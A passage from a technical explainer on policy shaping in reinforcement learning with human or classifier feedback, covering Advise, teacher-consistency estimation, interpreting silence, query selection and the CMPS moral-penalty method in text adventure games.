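| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
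| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the published table, the values for the two middle conditions don't match their headings. It lists L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 under "Reduced Consistency", and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency". The headings are almost certainly correct and the values swapped, so the table above pairs each set of scores with the values that fit its heading. Griffith and colleagues attribute the worst result, −2.87, to reduced consistency, which fits this reading. They also write that action biasing and reward shaping performed about as well as Advise in two of the cases they plotted, which is true only if the headings are correct.

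Advise had the highest score in six of the eight tests. With constant, perfect feedback, it led the next-best method by 0.19 in Pac-Man and 0.29 in Frogger. In Pac-Man with moderate feedback (L = 0.5, C = 0.8), both action biasing and reward shaping beat Advise. Griffith and colleagues attribute action biasing's success partly to frequent feedback, which gave the agent an extra push towards the goal without trapping it in loops. In Frogger with C = 0.55, action biasing scored slightly higher than Advise, but by less than the variation between runs.

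Labels that are correct only 55% of the time carry very little information, which explains why Advise gained nothing from them. At C = 0.8, a correct action gains an average of 0.6 net "right" labels per comment, so about three comments bring its weight to 16. At C = 0.55, it gains only 0.1 per comment, each net label multiplies the weight by only 1.22, and reaching 16 takes about 140 comments. Advise did almost no harm in this condition, but the teacher that commented only a tenth of the time and was always right helped much more. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) likewise found that the reward collected depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was and only slightly on how frequent it was.

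Control sharing failed so badly because a single label raises B to 1, which makes the agent always follow the feedback. 500 time steps later, it still follows the feedback half of the time. With a teacher that comments on every action and is wrong 45% of the time, the agent rarely uses what it has learned.

The comparison gave Advise an advantage when feedback was poor. Griffith and colleagues gave it the teacher's true consistency each time, but kept the rivals at settings they had tuned by hand for perfect feedback. They acknowledge that other settings might have improved the rivals' results, but argue that giving the rivals the value of C would not have been enough, because no formula connects C with the size of r or with the rates at which B rises and falls. The tests therefore show that Advise can adjust to a teacher of known reliability without new tuning, but not how it compares with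 rivals tuned for each teacher.

### Larger rewards and a larger board

Griffith and colleagues also tested how much the rival methods' settings mattered. In action biasing, when 80% of labels were correct, rewards of 100, 500 and 1,000 points could all give good results in both games, so a designer could be wrong by a factor of ten and still benefit from the feedback. When 55% were correct, the condition in which 1,000 points did so much harm in Pac-Man, the agent did best with a reward of 0, which amounts to ignoring the teacher. So at a given level of reliability, the exact number of points mattered less than the argument from reward ambiguity might suggest.

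The speed at which feedback fades was a more serious problem. Griffith and colleagues enlarged the Frogger board to 6 by 6 squares with four cars, which produced 33,360 states. Labelling these by hand was no longer practical, so they ran the learner 500 times, for 50,000 episodes each, and took the action with the highest learned value in each state as the correct one. The new teacher, based on these labels, gave moderate feedback, and every method kept its settings from the small board.

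Advise still learned faster than the agent without feedback, while the three rivals performed about the same as that agent. In the rivals, a label's influence fades by 0.001 per time step, so it disappears after 1,000 steps even if the agent has not returned to the state, as often happens on a large board. Slower fading would presumably have helped, but the new rate would have had to be found by trial and error. Advise needed no such change, because its counts do not fade and the teacher's consistency does not depend on the size of the board.

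### When the estimate of consistency is wrong

With a real teacher, the designer has to estimate C. The table below applies different estimates to the gardener's labels for the three paths.

| Assumed C | Effect of each "right" on an action's weight | Final probabilities (pond, rose garden, playground) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| 0.55 | × 1.22 | 0.29, 0.48, 0.24 |
| 0.8 | × 4 | 0.85, 0.13, 0.02 |
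| 0.95 | × 19 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| 0.2 | × 0.25 | 0.01, 0.29, 0.70 |

An estimate of C that is too low makes the agent underuse feedback, and one that is too high makes it nearly certain after only a few labels. Griffith and colleagues tested both errors on the small boards, with a teacher that commented half of the time and was right 80% of the time when it did. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as it did without feedback. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than with the true value of 0.8. (The model requires C to be less than 1, so they presumably used a number just below it.) The teacher commented so often that correct labels probably soon outnumbered wrong ones for most actions, so the agent benefited from following the majority with near certainty.

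They warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially if feedback is rare. The full version of the paper recommends the closest possible overestimate, while a shorter version by Griffith and colleagues recommends an estimate as close as possible to the true value. The shorter version's advice is safer because the benefit of overestimating appeared in two small games with one kind of teacher.

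Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, tested much larger errors in a similar Pac-Man game. Their simulated teachers commented on 20% of actions and had true consistencies as low as 0.2. Assuming 0.8 for all of them severely hurt the agent's performance. A teacher with a consistency of 0.2 is wrong four times out of five, so the agent multiplied an action's weight by 4 when it should have divided by 4.

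Their remedy is to estimate C while the agent learns, by checking the labels against the agent's own experience. For each action in each state, the program first computes the probability P that the action is best, from the agent's policy and the labels together. It then estimates consistency as the share of labels that were probably correct:

estimated C = [ P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels ] / total number of labels

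If an action has three "right" labels and one "wrong", and P is 0.9, the estimate is (2.7 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7. The program recomputes P with this estimate, repeats the two steps, and then averages the estimates over the states the agent visits. The average gives more weight to states with many labels and large learned values.

In a test with eight teachers whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did with a fixed estimate of 0.8 or with no feedback. Each teacher has a separate C, and the program multiplies their feedback policies together. A teacher with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because once the agent detects that a teacher is usually wrong, it can do the opposite of what that teacher recommends, as in the last row of the table.

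This remedy works against a teacher who objects to behaviour that the task rewards. At the flower bed, the robot's own policy gave crossing a probability of 0.67. If the gardener has said "wrong" three times there, and the program starts from C = 0.5, the first round estimates the gardener's consistency at 0.33, and further rounds lower it. If most of the gardener's feedback were of this kind, the robot would treat each objection as a recommendation to cross. A low estimate can reveal a conflict between the teacher and the reward function, but not which of them is at fault. Yamagata and colleagues recognise that the teacher may not be the cause, and suggest that whoever manages the system also check the reward function.

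### What the assumptions cost

Advise treats every label as independent evidence, which assumes that the gardener's mistakes are independent of one another. This was true of the simulated teacher, but a person who misunderstands something will make the same mistake each time. If the gardener wrongly believes that the playground path is open and praises it five times, its weight rises by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024. All five labels come from one belief, so together they justify a factor of 4 at most. A misconception shared by several teachers has the same effect.

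A reviewer of the paper by Griffith and colleagues raised a related concern about skilled trainers, who change their standards on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback would guide the agent's exploration, and that its own learned policy should produce the right behaviour once the feedback stopped. This may well happen, but Δ does not shrink when feedback stops, so the agent's own experience has to outweigh every "right" the trainer gave at earlier stages. It would help here if the influence of feedback faded over time, as it does in action biasing, even though that fading severely weakened the method on the large board.

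Assuming that only one action is best can make the feedback policy favor one of several equally good actions. Suppose the pond and rose garden paths are equally good, and the gardener always approves of both. If the robot happens to have received five "right" labels for the pond path and two for the rose garden, the weights are 1,024 and 16. The feedback policy makes the pond path 64 times as likely, although the gardener has never suggested that it is better. The robot then takes the pond path more often and receives still more "right" labels there. If the probability that each path is good were calculated separately, the values would be 0.999 and 0.94.

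When a reviewer called the assumption of a single best action per state too strong, Griffith and colleagues answered that it extracts more information from each label, since a "yes" to one action also counts as a "no" to the rest. If a person approved several actions, those would still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly. They expected that a person would usually favour one of them. Their experiments could not test this because, wherever a state had more than one best action, they took 10 points off the reward for all but one of them.

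Sahni and colleagues later tested policy shaping in small grid worlds where the ties remained. They also replaced the single C with separate probabilities for good and bad actions. They assumed that a best action would be called "good" with probability 0.7 and "bad" with probability 0.3, while any other action would be called "good" with probability 0.2 and "bad" with probability 0.6. With these numbers, the odds that an action is best rise by a factor of 3.5 after praise but only halve after criticism.

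In one of these worlds, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of them lined with pits that ended the episode. With a simulated teacher that insisted on the route past the pits, the agent's average reward stopped being significantly below the optimum after 109 episodes, compared with 177 for a permissive teacher that approved of both routes. A teacher that insisted on the safe route did better still. Ruling out a good alternative can evidently help, because it leaves the agent with less to explore. But in a larger world where the agent started each episode from a random square, the permissive teacher did better than those that insisted on one route. The agent needed to know what to do everywhere, including on routes that the insistent teachers had discouraged.

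Two reviewers also considered the games too simple or the gains too small for the amount of feedback required, and one wanted tests in which the teacher commented on fewer than 1% of actions. The lowest rate Griffith and colleagues tried was 10%. Sparse feedback is a particular problem for Advise because Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state. A "wrong" at one flower bed has no effect at the next, even if the two look identical. Yamagata and colleagues list the same limitation for their own extension. Dividing a continuous world into small enough pieces would leave very few labels for each.

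## Collecting feedback from real people

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with simulated teachers, whose mistakes were random. Cederborg and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers, and the agent learned faster from the volunteers' labels. The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and the agent's score depended on how it interpreted that silence.

### Twenty-six people and the same Pac-Man videos

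Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised judging on one video. They then judged two more five-minute videos, each on a different board, by pressing one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". The researchers had made the videos by playing the game themselves, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move to give people time to judge it.

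Because the games were recordings, every volunteer judged the same actions. If each had trained a live agent, some would have seen more useful situations than others, and the researchers could not have told good teaching from luck. But the recorded player never improved, so the study could not show how people's standards shift as an agent learns.

A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games with one person's full set of labels available from the start. The researchers set C at 0.7 for everyone. They also dropped Advise's assumption that each state has only one best action, and calculated each action's probability of being good separately. An action with one more "right" label than "wrong" got a probability of 0.7, an action with one more "wrong" than "right" got 0.3, and an unlabelled action got 0.5.

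Q-learning eventually solved both boards without help, so the researchers measured how well the agent played on average over the 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

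People's labels raised the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, while the simulated teacher's raised it by 18 on each. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher to do better. They had built it from a policy that always won, and it approved an action only if that policy would have chosen it. It therefore criticised moves on other winning routes, while people approved of several good strategies. Its feedback still helped because it was right when only one move would escape the ghost.

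*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* describes a similar weakness in simulated trainers that specialised in one way of doing a task. They collected more reward than other trainers from the usual starting position, but had learned little about states off their own route.

The comparison is therefore better evidence about this simulated teacher than about people in general. A simulated teacher that approved every winning move might have beaten the volunteers, but the researchers did not test one. The 95% confidence intervals for the volunteers, about 1 point either way on the first board and 4 on the second, are also too narrow to predict how another person would do. This is because the researchers treated all 780 learning runs as independent, although each volunteer's labels were used in 30 of them.

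### What silence means

After the volunteers had judged both videos, the researchers told them that the agent would now interpret silence, and split them into two groups of 13. They told one group that silence would mean Pac-Man had made no mistake, and asked them to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. They told the other group that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and asked them to press "correct" for reasonable moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

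Telling people that silence meant approval lowered the scores to about the level of the simulated teacher, while the opposite instruction made little difference. The scores probably fell because people who thought silence meant approval stopped pressing "correct" for moves that were merely reasonable. The agent apparently ignored silence in this comparison, so it would have lost that information.

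The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Counting unlabelled actions as "right" improved learning on both boards. It worked better than counting them as "wrong", even when the volunteers had been told that silence meant disapproval. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) concludes from this study that an agent must adjust its interpretation of silence to the teacher's instructions, but that conclusion does not fit this result.

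Counting silence as approval may have helped because people tend to stay silent when they approve. But Cederborg and colleagues point out that their choice of videos may account for part of the benefit. They trained one agent with every action in the videos labelled "good" and another with every action labelled "bad", and the agent trained on "good" labels did significantly better. The recorded player sometimes won, while a random player almost always dies in this game, so the recorded actions were better than random ones. Counting silence as approval therefore made the agent imitate a fairly good player, even if the volunteers didn't mean their silence as approval.

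Treating silence as approval could do harm when an agent is still learning and most of its actions are bad. If a gardener went to lunch, every flower bed the robot crossed in the meantime would count as an approved action. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) surveys agents that detect a person's reaction to an error from brain signals, and these generally treat the absence of such a signal as approval or as no feedback. Cederborg and colleagues suggest interpreting silence differently for each teacher, since it might mean "acceptable" from one person, "poor but not disastrous" from another, and nothing from a third.

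### Which question to ask

*Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) uses yes-or-no labels for whether an action was the best one, because they demand less of people than scores do and mistakes in them are easier to correct. People may also leave parts of a finer scale almost unused. When eight people rated recordings of an agent for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), some put only a single recording in certain rating classes. However, a "no" label doesn't show which other action would have been right.

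In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2018) compared criticism with direct instructions. Twenty-four people who were not machine-learning experts trained two agents in a computer game to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak. One agent used policy shaping and learned from spoken praise and criticism. The other learned from the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Participants found the second agent less frustrating and more intelligent. It also needed less training time and collected more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input.

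The two agents differed in how they used feedback as well as in the kind of feedback they took. The agent that took instructions followed each one immediately, kept going in the same direction for several steps, and did the same whenever it returned to the state where it had received the instruction. The policy-shaping agent only became more likely to do what the person wanted. It also relied on software trained on film reviews to classify remarks such as "You're wasting time" as praise or criticism. Krening and Feigh found that people became frustrated when an agent followed advice only some of the time, because it seemed to be ignoring them. Advise could cause the same frustration, since it also changes only the probabilities of actions. However, a teacher can give instructions only if they know a better action.

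People can also say how sure they are. In the frozen-lake task used by Dagenais and David, each rating of a tile comes with an uncertainty between 0 and 1. If the vehicle starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of its four moves and the adviser rates the tile to its right +2, their formulas raise the probability of moving right to 0.57 with an uncertainty of 0, 0.35 with 0.5, and 0.28 with 0.8. A rating of −2 with no uncertainty lowers the probability to 0, so an adviser who is certain but wrong can rule out a good route.

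They tested this on a lake of 12 by 12 tiles, where the vehicle earned 1 point each time it reached the goal in 10,000 attempts. It averaged 698 points without advice and 9,900 with a simulated adviser that rated every tile with no uncertainty. A human adviser who rated only some of the tiles achieved these averages:

| Uncertainty | Human rated 10% of tiles | Human rated 5% of tiles |
|---|---|---|
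| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

A few well-chosen ratings were almost as useful as a complete set. However, the human adviser was one of the two researchers and knew the full map. The uncertainty was also set artificially, so an accurate rating could carry an uncertainty of 0.8. The test shows how much is lost when a well-informed adviser's ratings are discounted, but not how useful advice is from people who really are unsure.

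### Labels that arrive late

Pausing after every move, as in the Pac-Man videos, leaves little doubt about which action a label refers to. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list this as one way to handle delayed feedback, but a moving robot cannot always stop. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains that TAMER instead assumes a probability for each possible delay and uses these probabilities to divide the credit for each label among the preceding steps.

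*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of delayed feedback with simulated observers in a maze and a taxi game. A label arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6, and two steps late with probability 0.1. An agent that applied every label to its latest action would apply 70% of them to the wrong action. In these tests, feedback could harm existing algorithms that ignored the delay. The paper's own agent incorrectly treated all three delays as equally likely, but still benefited from the feedback. A designer using Advise could similarly add a third of a label to the count for each of the last three actions.

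Arakawa and colleagues also had the observer leave before training ended, as a real person might. This hurt the earlier algorithms they tested, but their own continued to work well. It learns to predict the observer's feedback and can keep using those predictions, although it gradually gives them less weight.

### Estimating reliability and merging several people

Setting the consistency C at 0.7 for all 26 volunteers ignored any differences between them. Yamagata and colleagues estimated C for each teacher during learning, using a method that had already appeared in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019). That method produces a single number for each teacher. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of C, so a few labels do not move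 the estimate far.

The program's estimate of a teacher's accuracy depends heavily on its starting assumption, which is that each teacher has already given 90 correct labels and 10 incorrect ones. Suppose a new teacher is right only 30% of the time. Even if the program could tell which labels were wrong, its estimate after 100 labels would still be (90 + 30) / 200 = 0.6. The estimate would take 200 labels to fall to 0.5, and until then the agent would follow the teacher's labels when it should reverse them. Starting with 9 correct labels and 1 incorrect one would shorten this period to 20 labels, but would make the early estimates less stable.

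In a Pac-Man test with simulated teachers, agents that estimated C, the probability that a teacher's feedback is correct, did well whether its true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. But the best result came from an agent that assumed 0.8 when that was the true value. C is therefore worth measuring before training, for example by asking people to label some actions with known answers. Some of these actions should be difficult to judge, because someone who recognises that walking into a ghost is a mistake may still misjudge a long route. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of states, which could reveal a teacher who is unreliable only in some situations.

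Because the program multiplies the teachers' feedback policies together, a reliable teacher can outweigh a majority. Suppose three gardeners have consistencies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first calls a path "right" and the other two call it "wrong". The first label multiplies the path's weight by 9, and the second divides it by 1.5. The third gardener is usually mistaken, so a "wrong" from them multiplies the weight by about 2.33. Together, the three labels multiply the path's weight by 14.

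This calculation assumes that everyone is trying to give the same correct answer. If one gardener wants to protect the flowers and the others want parcels delivered quickly, then before merging their labels, someone has to decide whose priorities the robot should follow.

### When to ask for a label

People have limited time, so it matters which actions the agent asks them to judge. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the program looks back over the actions the agent has taken and calculates the probability p that each was the best available. It then asks about the actions with the highest uncertainty. For a state with N actions, the calculation is:

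p′ = p / [ p + (1 − p) / (N − 1) ]

uncertainty = −p′ × log₂(p′) − (1 − p′) × log₂(1 − p′)

The uncertainty is highest when p is 1/N, which means the program has no evidence for or against the action. The delivery robot's final probabilities for its three paths were 0.85 for the pond, 0.13 for the rose garden and 0.02 for the playground. Their uncertainties are 0.41, 0.78 and 0.24, so if the robot had tried all three paths, the program would ask about the rose garden first.

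The researchers compared this method with asking about randomly chosen actions and with using no feedback. All the teachers were simulated, with consistencies from 0.3 to 0.9. The scores for the games are areas under the learning curve, which are higher when the agent learns faster. The blood glucose scores are the percentage of time during training that an insulin-dosing agent kept a virtual diabetes patient's blood glucose within the target range.

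| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 |
| Frozen lake, many routes | 0 | 33 | 35 |
| Frozen lake, maze | 0 | 19 | 26 |
| Blood glucose, child | 37 | 50 | 54 |
| Blood glucose, adolescent | 46 | 70 | 76 |
| Blood glucose, adult | 61 | 80 | 89 |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. Choosing which questions to ask helped more when few routes were good, as in the frozen-lake maze. The researchers suggest that when many routes work, the program may be uncertain only because several actions are equally good, in which case labeling one of them helps little.

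Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking for feedback only when learning gets worse or stops improving. Their method also limits the total number of questions and waits after each one. They tested it with a simulated teacher and a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The arm succeeded 61% of the time without feedback and 100% of the time with it. The method used 13.2% of the question budget, compared with 26.6% for asking at every step, but asking at random achieved the same success rate with 12.6%. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task. Their method adds feedback to the reward, so it is not policy shaping, but a policy-shaping agent could use the same rule for when to ask. Designers considering any of these methods should test random questions first, because they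 are easy to implement.

### Signs of bad feedback in the learning curve

To tell whether feedback is harming an agent's learning, a designer needs to compare its learning curve with that of an otherwise identical agent trained without feedback. If the shaped agent does worse from the start, it may be applying labels to the wrong actions or using a badly wrong value of C. If the curves are nearly the same, the feedback has little effect. Cederborg and colleagues expect this when there are very few labels, when "right" and "wrong" labels cancel out, or when C is close to 0.5.

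Feedback can also improve early performance but lower the reward in later episodes. This happened in one of Krening and Feigh's simulations when each instruction lasted five steps instead of one. The agent repeatedly walked into walls because it kept following old instructions in new squares, and the simulated teacher, which gave advice only 20% of the time, was slow to correct it. Krening and Feigh point out that a person would have intervened quickly.

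The learning curve can dip for reasons other than bad labels. On the second Pac-Man board, learning levelled off or dipped slightly because some agents learned to take the central food pellet too early. This earned an immediate reward but sometimes let the ghost trap them, and some runs did not settle on a good policy until around game 750. An agent without feedback can make the same mistake, which is another reason to train one for comparison.

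A designer can first replay a few labelled actions with the teacher to check that each label is attached to the action the teacher meant. Delayed labels or swapped keys can make a careful person look unreliable. If the estimated consistency is low for every teacher, such a fault is more likely than a whole group of bad teachers, although the teachers may also disagree with the reward. The designer can then check how the agent interprets silence and what value of C it uses.

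Teachers' impressions of whether their feedback helped are less dependable. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent in a small grid game. After each round, the program switched to whichever of several pretrained policies best matched the corrections. In a group that received every update automatically, the new policy was better 74% of the time on the board where people had given feedback, but only 65% of the time across 18 boards.

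Other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. When the new policy was worse overall, people who watched both on the board they had just corrected chose the better one 42% of the time, compared with 73% for people who watched them on a board where the two policies' scores differed most. Solomon and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to assume that an update is an improvement.

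## Letting a classifier judge actions during training

Even when questions are chosen carefully, a learning agent can take far more actions than people could judge. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play text games, running eight copies of a game at once for up to 15,000 steps. If each step advances every copy, that makes up to 120,000 actions, and judging them at two seconds each would take a person about 67 hours. The researchers repeated this training 125 times for every method they tested. Shaping the choice of action also requires judging every option before the agent picks one, which multiplies the work.

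The researchers replaced the person with a classifier and called their method Commonsense Morality Policy Shaping (CMPS). The classifier learned from descriptions of everyday conduct that people had labelled in advance, and it applied what it had learned to each new action. This also removes a weakness of Advise, in which marking an action wrong at one flower bed has no effect at the next.

### Games that reward bad behaviour

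The 25 games are text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "go west". The games award points for solving puzzles, and these points are the agent's reward.

To measure how much harm an agent does, a group of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every place where the player does something good or bad. Each mark records whether the act affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2 and trespassing as 1. By these marks, 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert playthroughs are immoral, so the reward sometimes favours actions that the classifier is meant to prevent.

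The marks are a rough measure. Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenes always agreed on the broad category. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers 210 marked situations, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. But the workers agreed with the students about whether the act was good or bad only 67% of the time, and gave exactly the same label 24% of the time. The students had marked each kind of act without regard to circumstances, so breaking into a house always counts as bad, while the workers could take the story into account.

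### Subtracting 10 points

A game such as *Zork I* allows roughly 10¹⁴ commands at each step, far too many to evaluate. Hendrycks and colleagues started from an agent called CALM, which uses the language model GPT-2 to propose a short list of plausible commands. A network trained by Q-learning estimates the Q-value of each command, and a softmax turns the estimates into probabilities.

CMPS adds a check before the softmax. The program turns each proposed command into a sentence, such as "I kill troll.", and passes it to RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers had trained to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct. RoBERTa returns a score for how immoral the sentence is. If the score is above 0.39, the program subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value:

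shaped value of a = Q(s, a) − 10 × flag(a)

Here flag(a) is 1 for a command whose score exceeds the threshold and 0 for any other.

At the junction in the park, crossing the flower bed, following the path and standing still had Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. If a classifier flags crossing, subtracting a penalty of 10 gives it a shaped value of −8. The robot then crosses about once in 11,000 choices, follows the path with probability 0.73 and stands still with probability 0.27. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the subtraction as effectively a ban.

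The penalty rules out a command only relative to the other options. If the classifier flags every command on the list, all of them lose 10 points and their probabilities don't change. The robot may also still choose a flagged command if its Q-value is much higher than the rest. If crossing had a Q-value of 15 instead of 2, the robot would still cross 98% of the time. The designer therefore has to choose the size of the penalty, but any number far larger than the usual gaps between Q-values will work, so this is easier than finding the right size for a reward.

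### Less harm, and very little progress

Agents tend to get stuck early in these games, so they would meet only a few of the marked situations if they always started at the beginning. The researchers started the agents at five points, after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the steps in an expert's playthrough. This increased the number of different marks that CALM encountered by 240%.

Immorality in the table below is the total seriousness of the harm done to others in one episode, averaged over all games and starting points. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned. The oracle is a version of CMPS that uses the students' marks instead of the classifier.

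| Agent | Immorality | Completion | Immorality per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM, no shaping | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CMPS with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

CMPS lowered immorality from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39%. The paper's text gives the fall as 64%, which is close to the result of dividing it by 1.90 instead of 3.13. The text also reports a fall in 23 of the 25 games, but the per-game results show a fall in 22 and a rise in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*.

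Two games account for about half of the total fall in immorality. It dropped from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. In the other 23 games, the average fell by about a quarter, from 2.53 to 1.88. CALM did the most harm in *Starcross* but made no progress there, which means that much of the harm the classifier prevented in that game did not help the agent win.

CMPS also did less harm than CALM at every stage of training. A classifier that already recognises murder can steer the agent away from it on the first step, but a penalty in the reward has no effect until the agent has committed some murders and learned from them.

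Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the method does not sacrifice performance. Completion barely changed, but the unshaped agent earned less than 4% of the available points, so it had little performance to lose. The expert's playthroughs have an immorality of 14.12 per episode, even though they contain few unnecessary immoral acts. An agent good enough to finish these games would probably meet puzzles that it could solve only by doing something the classifier forbids, and the experiment provides little evidence about how much the ban would reduce its completion.

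Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested different moral weights in *Suspect*, a murder mystery, using hand-made moral labels in place of RoBERTa. In *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, Șerbănescu (2023) found that an agent with a very large moral weight committed no immoral acts and completed 1.81% of the game, against 1.34% for an agent with a weight of 4. Șerbănescu notes that *Suspect* suits such an agent, since destroying evidence or behaving suspiciously tends to lose the game. In *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, Lubbers (2023) found a larger loss of progress in the same game, where an agent that ignored morality reached 7% completion and agents that took it into account reached 3% at most. Both theses rest on very few runs, and Șerbănescu and Lubbers warn that results vary from run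 to run because the language model proposes different commands each time.

### What the classifier missed

With the oracle, immorality fell to 0.13. Subtracting the same 10 points therefore prevents almost all the harm when the labels are correct, and nearly all the harm that remained under CMPS came from the classifier's mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the last 0.13 to situations the underlying agent could not avoid. This fits the method, because when every proposed command is harmful, they all lose 10 points and their ranking stays the same.

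RoBERTa was a weak judge, answering 63.4% of the questions correctly in a hard test of everyday morality. The researchers also had GPT-2 propose 100 commands at each step of the expert playthroughs and compared RoBERTa's scores with the students' marks. RoBERTa scored a randomly chosen immoral command higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier falls short partly because it receives the command without the scene. In *Ballyhoo*, which takes place in a circus, the player can type "get glasses" to try to steal a blind guard's sunglasses, and "go west" to enter a tent that is off limits. The students marked both acts as immoral. RoBERTa receives only "I get glasses." and "I go west.", and even a perfect reader could not find anything wrong with those sentences. The oracle had a great advantage because it tried every proposed command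 in the game and then read the students' mark. A classifier that also received the scene could close some of the gap to 0.13, but not the part that depends on how an act turns out.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.39 so that the classifier would flag 10% of the harmless commands in this test. Harmless commands greatly outnumber harmful ones, so most flags may be mistakes. If 5 out of 100 commands are harmful and the classifier catches 2 of them, it will also flag about 10 of the 95 harmless ones. These mistakes hardly reduced completion, presumably because the agent usually had another command on its list that served just as well. In a task with only one way forward, a false alarm could block the agent. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful commands through, including any that the agent learns to favour because the classifier misses them.

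### Raw scores, wellbeing and reward penalties

Hendrycks and colleagues compared CMPS with three alternatives that used the same underlying agent.

| Method | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Raw scores, no threshold | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Wellbeing classifier | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty with oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| CMPS with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

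In the version without a threshold, the program subtracted 10 times the classifier's score from each Q-value. This did worse on both measures, which the researchers attributed to noise in the scores. For example, two harmless commands with scores of 0.05 and 0.30 lose 0.5 and 3 points, and the difference of 2.5 makes the second command 12 times less likely relative to the first. With a threshold of 0.39, neither loses any points. Removing the threshold also reduces the penalty for commands with moderate scores above it. A command with a score of 0.45 loses 4.5 points instead of 10, so some of the extra harm probably came from the weaker penalty and not from noise.

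This result need not conflict with Advise, even though Advise gains from treating weak evidence differently from strong evidence. Advise works with probabilities based on a known error rate, whereas a score of 0.30 from RoBERTa may not mean a 30% chance that the act is wrong. A threshold discards the information in the exact score, but that loses little if the scores are unreliable.

The wellbeing version used a classifier that estimated how pleasant a situation is, and flagged commands whose predicted pleasantness was too low. It recognised immoral commands less reliably, ranking them above harmless ones only 59.4% of the time, and the agent did more harm overall. For the most serious acts, however, the immorality total was lower with this classifier, at 0.040 compared with 0.054. This is a 26% reduction, although the paper gives 34%, apparently because of the same error as before. Such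 acts were so rare that the difference may not mean much. The researchers suggest combining the two classifiers as a next step.

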